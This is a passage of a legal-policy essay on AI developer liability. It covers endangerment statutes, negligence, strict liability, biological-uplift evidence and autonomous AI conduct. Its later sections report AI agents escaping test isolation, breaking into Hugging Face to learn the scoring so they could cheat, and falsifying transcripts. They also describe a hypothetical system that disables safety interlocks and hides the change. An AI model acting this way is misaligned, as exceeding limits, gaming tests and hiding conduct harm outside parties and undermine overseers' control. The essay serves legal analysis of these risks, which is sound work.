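The law has long punished people for creating risks even when no harm results. Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Typical cases are firing a gun towards a house or driving at a crowd. The wording is broad enough to include publishing a dangerous model. But prosecutors normally use the offence when the danger is immediate and resembles something that has killed people before, and in the pandemic case a stranger would first have to download the model and work for months. The maximum sentence under the Code is one year, which would do little to deter a large company's executives.

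Section 220.2, on causing or risking catastrophe, looks more promising. It punishes anyone who causes a catastrophe by explosion, fire, flood, poison gas, radioactive material or something similarly destructive, or by "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by using such means is a misdemeanour.

Pennsylvania enacted a stronger version, which makes risking a catastrophe a felony. In 1985 its highest court applied the offence to men who had dumped large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the court held that the prosecution needed to prove only a risk of widespread harm, even though government action had contained much of the pollution. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a reckless release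 on the ground that the police had caught the attacker in time.

It is unclear whether a model counts as one of the dangerous means. Courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the list before it, and everything on Pennsylvania's list does physical damage directly, with one exception. The text published by FindLaw also covers unlawfully selling or providing licences or permits to transport hazardous materials. A permit can lead to harm only when someone else transports the materials, so Pennsylvania already treats enabling another person's dangerous act as a possible means of catastrophe. But a defendant would reply that the legislature had to mention permits by name and has not mentioned software.

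New Jersey's version avoids this problem. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), anyone who "recklessly creates a risk of widespread injury or damage" commits a crime even if no harm occurs. The subsection doesn't specify how the risk must be created, and serious injury to five people counts as widespread. Read literally, the law already covers the chief executive's decision to publish the weights.

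New Jersey's law is a good model for a drafter, but a conviction under it would still be difficult. The developer would argue that the attacker creates the risk, that a one-in-a-thousand risk is not substantial, and that nobody in 1978 meant to regulate publishing software. The judge might well resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour, because no court appears to have applied the offence to anything similar. A developer in California would also dispute New Jersey's power to prosecute it. The basic offence carries at most eighteen months in prison, and the higher grades for hazardous materials probably would not apply to a computer file.

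Some states have added disease to their lists without creating an offence that fits AI. The Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* covers the reckless release of a virus, including a bioengineered one, but requires death or serious injury to at least ten people, or substantial damage to five structures. It would fit a laboratory that carelessly released a virus better than the developer of an AI model the laboratory had consulted. Missouri also lists bacteria and viruses, but its offence requires the defendant to cause the catastrophe knowingly, according to Combs Waterkotte's *Causing catastrophe* (2024).

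Pennsylvania law goes further, punishing anyone who recklessly sells or delivers a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority if that causes injury, damages a water or food supply, or forces an evacuation. An AI model is not a weapon under that law or the federal one, but the offence shows that a legislature can apply a recklessness standard to a supplier without proof that the supplier wanted anyone to get hurt.

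Developers of hosted models might be liable for a related offence. Pennsylvania and New Jersey punish someone whose act threatened a catastrophe and who then knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Pennsylvania's statute applies if the person could take those steps without substantial risk to himself. If a developer discovered after release that its hosted model could guide an attacker, leaving it online for another month might be an offence, but only if the court accepted that the release had threatened a catastrophe. A developer that had published the weights would have few reasonable steps left to take.

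### Negligence and the Hand formula

Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main basis for civil claims against developers. Negligence law requires reasonable care in everything a developer does, so it can apply when a company uses a model internally, fails to protect weights from theft or publishes them for free. Product liability may not apply in those cases, because the developer has sold nothing.

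The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In symbols, the condition is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

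Suppose the developer could have delayed publication for three months to improve its safeguards, at a cost of $200 million. The delay would have cut the chance of an outbreak from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If an outbreak would kill a million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion, and lowering its probability by one in 2,000 is worth $5 billion. That is twenty-five times the cost of waiting, so publishing the next morning was negligent.

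The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an outbreak by more than one in 50,000. If the developer's experts persuaded the jury that the reduction was only one in 500,000, the delay would be worth only $20 million, and publishing immediately would be reasonable on this test. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably, but the formula is still useful because each side must state its assumptions to apply it. It also shows that a cheap safeguard can be worthwhile against even a very unlikely pandemic.

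Following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo. A developer that omitted a cheap safeguard could likewise be found in breach, even if its rivals had omitted it too.

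The main objection to negligence is that victims can't prove what happened inside a secretive company. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule in response. If a model does something clearly flawed, such as disabling the interlocks at the chemical works, a jury could find negligence from that behaviour alone. The rule works well for autonomous harm but less well for an assisted attack, because a model that answers a laboratory question correctly has not obviously malfunctioned, so the families would still need the developer's records.

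### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs with abnormally dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals, so the developer should pay for the harm however careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares it with blasting, which remains dangerous even after every precaution. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss, a limit that would not block a case about mass deaths.

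More importantly here, the current *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits the doctrine to activities that pose a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The chemical works might meet that condition. A pandemic attack is harder to fit because the man in the airport was not taking reasonable care, so legislation would probably be necessary to cover it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm would be added up over any twelve-month period, so twenty small attacks could count together. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had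 acted on its own. Ordinary deployers, universities and users would be exempt.

Under the bill, liability for open-weight models would cover reasonably foreseeable harm for five years after release. The time limit is hard to justify, because downloaded weights work just as well after five years. The bill also excludes narrow tools, so it would not cover a small model built to redesign viruses.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for harm without crediting them for the benefits to other people. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion, bring other people $4 billion in benefits and cause expected harm of $3 billion. Society would gain $3 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would withhold the model. A court applying a negligence standard could count the $4 billion in the developer's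 favour. Supporters of strict liability can reply that developers could often preserve most of those benefits by restricting only the model's dangerous biological help.

Bankruptcy is a more serious problem, and it affects negligence too. If the developer in the Hand example is worth $200 billion, it can lose no more than that, even though the outbreak would cost $10 trillion. Halving the risk would lower its expected liability by only $100 million, while the three-month delay would cost $200 million, so a company that cared only about money would publish immediately.

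To address this, Weil proposes requiring insurance and awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. In this example, the expected harm from an outbreak is $10 billion. If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, and punitive damages after that accident were $100 billion, the developer's expected payment would equal the full $10 billion. But a pandemic attack might come without a smaller accident first. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. Weil's proposal would improve developers' incentives, especially for autonomous systems that fail in small ways first, but it could not replace a ban on the most dangerous releases.

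### A corporate crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe argues that damages move money between parties without marking the conduct as wrong. He proposes a crime modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

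It would suit the chemical works well. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI system has no guilty mind in law. Prosecutors therefore cannot treat the system as the criminal and the company as its accomplice. Slabe's offence avoids this problem because the company is liable for its own failure to prevent the harm.

The obvious objection is that a defendant would have to prove its innocence. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence about its precautions, and that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. That reply is reasonable when the penalty is a fine on a company, but less so if the same rule could send an executive to prison. Krook would go further and create strict liability offences for developers when AI causes public harm or systemic risk. Slabe objects that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation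 a conviction is supposed to express.

A bigger weakness for pandemics is that Slabe's offence requires actual harm. A legislature could keep his division of the burden of proof but apply it before any harm occurs. The prosecutor would have to prove that a release created a catastrophic risk, and the company would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

### Postericide

In *Endangering humanity: an international crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime called postericide, which she defines as systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The conduct would be a crime even if the catastrophe never happened. She argues that international criminal law exists to protect humanity from the gravest wrongs, and that endangering nearly everyone alive, along with the people who would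 have come after them, is one of those wrongs.

The main objection to postericide is its high threshold. Causing an outbreak that killed a million people would be one of the worst crimes in history, but it would come nowhere near extinction, so the release judged throughout this section would not qualify. Prosecutors would also need evidence about an unprecedented event to prove that a model was fit to cause near extinction. Defenders can fairly reply that postericide is meant to supplement national offences, and that a crime can deserve a place in international law even if prosecutors almost never use it. But postericide would offer little help to a drafter trying to stop the release of a model that could start an ordinary pandemic.

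## Measuring how far a model raises the risk of an engineered pandemic

The chief executive in the earlier example had a report that put the risk at one in a thousand. Few real developers have such a definite estimate, so a court that weighs probability and magnitude will need to know how experts estimate the risk and how far to trust the result. Experts start from uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using only the tools they would have without it.

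### Tests, red teams and planning trials

Knowledge tests cost the least to run but provide the weakest evidence. A developer gives the model hard biology questions and compares its score with specialists' scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants in the institute's survey had not expected that until after 2030.

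A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. A low score can help a developer's defence if the testers tried hard to get correct answers and the model's output reflected its full ability.

Some newer tests require the model to do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code written by an OpenAI model produced the intended DNA. Developers often argue that an attacker's lack of hands-on laboratory skill will stop him. This result weakens that argument a little, although he would still need the robot and the materials.

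In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how dangerous the model's help is. They can recognise good advice and may find an ability that no fixed test covers. But they already know what to ask, the exercise usually has no comparison group, and the result depends on a few people's opinions. Red-teaming therefore gives an idea of the most help the model can offer a skilled user, which may be much more than a less skilled user would get.

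In planning trials, some participants write an attack plan with the model's help, others write one with only the internet, and specialists grade the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, whose findings have changed over time. Two trials in 2024, one with fifteen teams and one by Anthropic with thirty experts, found no significant uplift. Anthropic later measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026 a study of 57 novices found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

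Most of these trials compare a model with the internet, but a court may also need to know what a release adds to the models already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that made this comparison. Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without knowing which model they had. Reflection concedes that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial did not test whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

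This comparison suits the dispute over rival models, but it can miss an increase in risk that builds up over many releases. If each new model gives 20% more help than the one before, and every developer compares its model only with the previous one, each trial may be too small to detect the difference. After ten releases, the help will still have grown about sixfold. The law should therefore require a comparison with the internet as well.

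### The laboratory trial

A good plan can still fail in the laboratory, so a laboratory trial is the strongest evidence of uplift that anyone can ethically collect. The early trials had only eight or ten participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the only large one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models.

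Both groups could use the internet, and the 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off. Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used harmless stand-ins to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

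The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 in the AI group did (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. If the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

The AI group did slightly better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate in four of the five. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. The difference falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but reaches it if the analysis includes only people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

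Hong and colleagues then pooled the data to estimate the models' effect on a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate is that AI help multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval extends from a reduced chance of success to more than double the chance. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

A defendant would quote the 5.2% and a prosecutor would quote the 21 steps out of 22. The researchers had planned the comparison behind the 5.2% in advance, and added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished. The trial was too small to give a firm result on either measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula,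 a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

The result does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and those users. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.62, the top of the interval, gives about 17%, well short of the 40% the researchers had expected. The earlier formula for the chance that a model made the difference, 1 − 1/R, gives about 30% for the best estimate of a 1.42-fold uplift and 62% for a 2.62-fold one. If the same ratios applied to a whole attack, the families would probably lose a civil claim at the best estimate and win at the top of the interval.

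If a prosecutor multiplies the uplift across the three core tasks to get nearly 2.9 (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42), the court should reject that calculation. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, the estimated uplift for completing the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval that again includes no benefit.

The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that made the participants' work easier in some respects and harder in others. They received a working laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Some of the tasks were also simpler than those in a real attack. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas an attacker could practise for a year and might already have a biology degree. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university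 training may gain more from a model than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

Many participants also used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph to the model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This could mean that watching someone do the work teaches more than written advice, or that four hours of training in using AI was too little. The people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped.

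The biggest limitation is that the models date from the summer of 2025. Several generations have replaced them, and no comparable trial has tested the newer ones. Reflection says that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the experiments ended, so requiring a trial like theirs before every release would delay each one by most of a year. It would be better for the government to run large trials regularly, and for developers to use cheaper tests to show whether a new model is much more capable than the ones in the last trial.

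Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results beforehand. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists, whom a court would naturally call as expert witnesses, were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so this doesn't prove that they judge uplift poorly, but it is a reason to ask any expert for data as well as an opinion.

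### What the developers found in 2026

Developers' own assessments are more worrying than the trial, partly because they cover newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one.

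In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The company called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It therefore limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5, with filters on biological requests. It reached the same verdict for Claude Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1.

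These statements are useful evidence of what a developer knew, but their exact wording matters. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which may mean only that it was unsure and took a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

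For Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic came much closer to an admission, writing that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. When it launched Fable 5, it also wrote that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". A prosecutor would quote that sentence because "substantial risk" is a phrase used to define recklessness. The company would answer that it was describing the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce.

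A company can also change its own thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its finding that Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers fits the new wording more easily than the old. A statute that relies on developers' thresholds should therefore fix their meaning, or at least require notice before a company changes them.

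OpenAI rates its models on a separate scale, where a "High" rating in biology and chemistry indicates roughly the same danger as CB-1. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's low-latency models to receive that rating. The concern therefore now extends beyond each company's most powerful product.

Outsiders have checked little of this. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2. But it notes that the decision depends heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model, because the human participants had two to ten times its resources. Anthropic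 gave outside groups a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but the reviewers found no sign that outside groups had examined it for chemical and biological dangers.

The developers' findings are compatible with the laboratory trial, because they concern models a year apart and Anthropic's most serious warning is about well-resourced attackers, whom the trial did not study. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, describes a tabletop study in which teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If that summary is accurate, the gains may be greatest for people who already have some training. A company has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its model's power, so a court should give most weight to the underlying test results.

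### Design models and DNA orders

All this evidence concerns general-purpose models. Specialised biological design models, such as the start-up's virus model described earlier, are dangerous mainly because they could help a skilled team make a virus worse than known ones, rather than help a beginner make a known one. A trial with novices would therefore show little uplift from such a model, however dangerous it was.

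*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) treats these design models as a separate route to harm and finds the research on both routes immature and often speculative. Design models are also harder to test directly, because nobody can ethically make an altered pathogen to see whether it spreads between people. Testers therefore have to measure how well the model predicts harmless properties, or results that other researchers have measured but not published. Good results on these substitute tests are a warning sign, but they do not show that the model could design a pandemic virus.

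General-purpose models are starting to do the same work. Anthropic's tests for CB-2 now include designing biological sequences. The draft release ban should therefore base its testing duty on what a model can do with pathogens, not on its intended purpose.

An attacker with a design still needs the physical DNA, and most people would have to order it from a company. Suppliers can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous organism. These checks can stop an attacker whichever AI model he used. Hong and colleagues' trial supplied the materials, so its participants did not face these checks.

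US rules on screening DNA orders do not bind every private supplier. A developer shouldn't assume that screening will make up for a dangerous release, because an attacker could order from a supplier that skips the checks. AI may also help attackers evade screening, which was one of the three tasks on which Liu and colleagues found that agents outperformed the median expert. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends a centralised screening system and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Governments could improve screening far more quickly than they could recall a published model, so it is worth doing alongside a release ban.

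### From uplift to expected deaths

The risk from uplift depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many would die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates these numbers for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his dangerous scenario, an AI system enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan the attack. Hong and colleagues found no sign of a rise on that scale in 2025.

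In Righetti's model, the AI system would increase the number of people able to carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000, though very few of them would ever want to. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Because he assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic, this implies an attempt roughly every 130 years without the AI system and every 19 years with it. Attempts rise less steeply than the number of capable people because he assumes that those who gain the ability through AI are less likely to try than trained biologists.

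He estimates that the scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values that loss at about $100 billion, the level OpenAI defines as severe harm in its framework. Multiplying his central values gives a higher figure of about 22,500 deaths (an extra 0.9% chance of 2.5 million deaths). The published totals differ because they come from simulations across his whole range of assumptions, and the middle result of a simulation need not equal the product of the middle inputs. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his estimate of total deaths in the scenario, which ranges from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model reached a somewhat lower total of 8,000 a year, compared with his 14,000.

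The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on a broader question, the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The calculation below starts from that difference of 1.2 percentage points.

| Step | Value | Basis |
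|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of an epidemic each year | 1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2% | The median expert in the institute's survey |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 1 million | An assumption, within Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million |
| Extra expected deaths a year from all models | 1.2% × 1 million = 12,000 | Multiplication |
| Share due to this release | 10% | An assumption, as if ten similar models contributed equally |
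| Extra expected deaths a year from this release | 10% × 12,000 = 1,200 | Multiplication |

The calculation also assumes that a forecast for 2028 holds in other years, that the new capability causes the whole increase, and that nobody adds effective safeguards. The total matches Righetti's only by coincidence, since he used different probabilities and a higher death toll.

The share is the weakest assumption, because no survey or trial has measured it. If it is 1%, the release adds 120 expected deaths a year, which might be right when several downloadable models already give nearly the same help. If it is 100%, the release adds 12,000, which might be right for the first model to give that help to anyone who asks. The release therefore adds about a one in 830 chance of an epidemic each year, with a range from one in 8,300 to one in 83. The biologists' estimate of one in a thousand in the earlier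 example is plausible, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The results also depend on the assumed death toll. Using the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths would divide every result by ten, and using Righetti's 2.5 million would multiply it by two and a half.

There is also good reason to doubt the 1.2%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the abstract of the same study, reports that AI had already passed the virology test when the results came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already heading for 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel before revealing the laboratory results, its median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The members who replied again after learning the results lowered it to 0.2%. A difference in definitions can't explain the lower figure, because Parry and colleagues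 used a slightly wider one that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

The most likely explanation is that the first group treated success on the test as a sign that AI could transform laboratory work, and the trial suggested that it had not yet done so. When Parry and colleagues' panel considered a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, its median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If this release raised the risk by that 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.2, it would add 400 expected deaths a year instead of 1,200. Both figures may include deaths from laboratory accidents, which Parry and colleagues counted as human-caused, so they are not estimates of terrorism alone.

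A developer can fairly argue that no trial has yet found a fivefold uplift. A prosecutor can reply that nobody has run the trial on current models, and that the developer's own assessments put the danger higher than the 2025 results did. Settling that dispute could change the estimate more than refining the arithmetic would, which is a strong reason to fund a larger trial.

Safeguards also lower the estimate. The median expert in the institute's survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of DNA orders were compulsory. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk and, on the assumptions in the table, cut the deaths due to one release from 950 a year to 100. But the protections in the survey included keeping the weights private, so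 a developer that publishes its weights can't claim the full reduction.

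## Judging the risk from systems that act without human direction

Evidence of uplift is no help in judging the chemical works, where there was no attacker for the system to help.

Criminal law is hard to apply when an AI system acts without human direction, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which courts don't recognise in an AI system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the columnist Anita Chabria wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that the episode could count as "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human".

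An older rule deals with people who commit crimes through someone who can't be guilty. If a man sends a small child to steal, the law treats the man as the thief. But the rule requires that he intended the theft, so it doesn't cover the owner of the chemical works, who intended only to save money.

### Conduct that would be a crime if a person did it

American drafters avoid the problem by comparing the model's conduct with a human's. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk can come from a cyberattack or from conduct that, if a human had committed it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft", including theft by false pretences. In either case, the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, uses almost the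 same words but leaves out "supervision". The comparison only identifies the kinds of harm that the developer must guard against.

But a court can't apply this test until it decides what the imaginary human had in mind, because whether a death is murder depends on what the killer was thinking. Almost every death that a system causes becomes murder if the court imagines someone who meant to kill, but hardly any does if it imagines someone who wanted only to complete the assigned task.

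At the chemical works, the human equivalent is a manager who disables the interlocks to save money and hides the change. In most states, any resulting deaths would be murder only if the jury found extreme indifference to human life. Otherwise they would probably be manslaughter, which neither text lists. SB 1047 avoided this gap by covering any sufficiently serious crime instead of four named ones. The federal bill is also unclear because its definitions don't specify which state's law of murder or theft applies.

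The oversight condition also needs work. Suppose the system sent its operators a long log every day, and one of them clicked "accept" each morning without reading it. The developer would argue that a human was supervising, which would take the deaths outside the clause even though the click protected nobody. The *Singapore Consensus*, an agenda for safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. A statute should treat a particular act as overseen only if a person who understood it approved it or had a real chance to stop it.

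The clauses about autonomous conduct also matter for an engineered pandemic. The weapons clause covers a model that provides "assistance", which implies that somebody wants the help. If a system acted alone to have a virus made by laboratories that didn't know what they were making, it would arguably be assisting nobody. A prosecutor would then have to rely on the autonomous conduct clauses.

### Evading control

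Both texts have a separate clause for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The clause requires no crime, actual or hypothetical, and has no condition about oversight. It would probably cover the chemical works case because the system hid the change from the operators.

But neither text defines evasion. If the system had recorded the change openly in a log that nobody read, the developer could argue that the system had not evaded anyone. And if the same conduct by a human would be manslaughter, several hundred deaths might not fall under any listed cause.

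Open-weight models cause a further difficulty. A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, so it can argue that the model could not have evaded the developer's control. If a user then deliberately runs the model with no means of stopping it, the model hasn't evaded the user's control either.

Drafters can't simply borrow a technical definition, because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list clear red lines for control-undermining behaviour among the research still to be done. A workable legal test is whether the model exceeded the limits that people had set for it, or hid what it was doing. That test would also cover trivial incidents, such as a model editing the wrong file, but the casualty and damage thresholds would exclude them. The two clauses could read:

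> A model's conduct is a listed cause if no person who understood the particular act approved it or had a real chance to stop it, and if a person who did the same thing with the same information would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It is also a listed cause if the model exceeded the limits its developer or user set, or hid its conduct from them.

### The incidents of 2026

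None of the incidents that came to light in 2026 caused mass casualties, but several involved attacks on outsiders.

The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry.

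They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which is a small share of the agents OpenAI launched but more than half of those in contact with each other. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. A person who broke into another company's servers with that knowledge could hardly claim he thought he had permission.

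However, a court should treat such records with care. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. They also delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs.

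OpenAI has also told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

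### What developers can now foresee

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in for public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" when disclosing it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the same word in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

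An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. California argues that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is weak evidence of foreseeability by itself, because those warnings were about criminals using AI, not about the company's own tests.

The state's stronger argument is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Ignoring those signs would support a finding of recklessness about another intrusion, while missing them would support only a finding of negligence. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

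The argument is much easier to make for later incidents, because any large developer now knows that agents can leave a test environment and attack a stranger's computers. Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesman said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. His complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it also means that no major laboratory can claim to be unaware of the danger.

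### From a break-in to mass casualties

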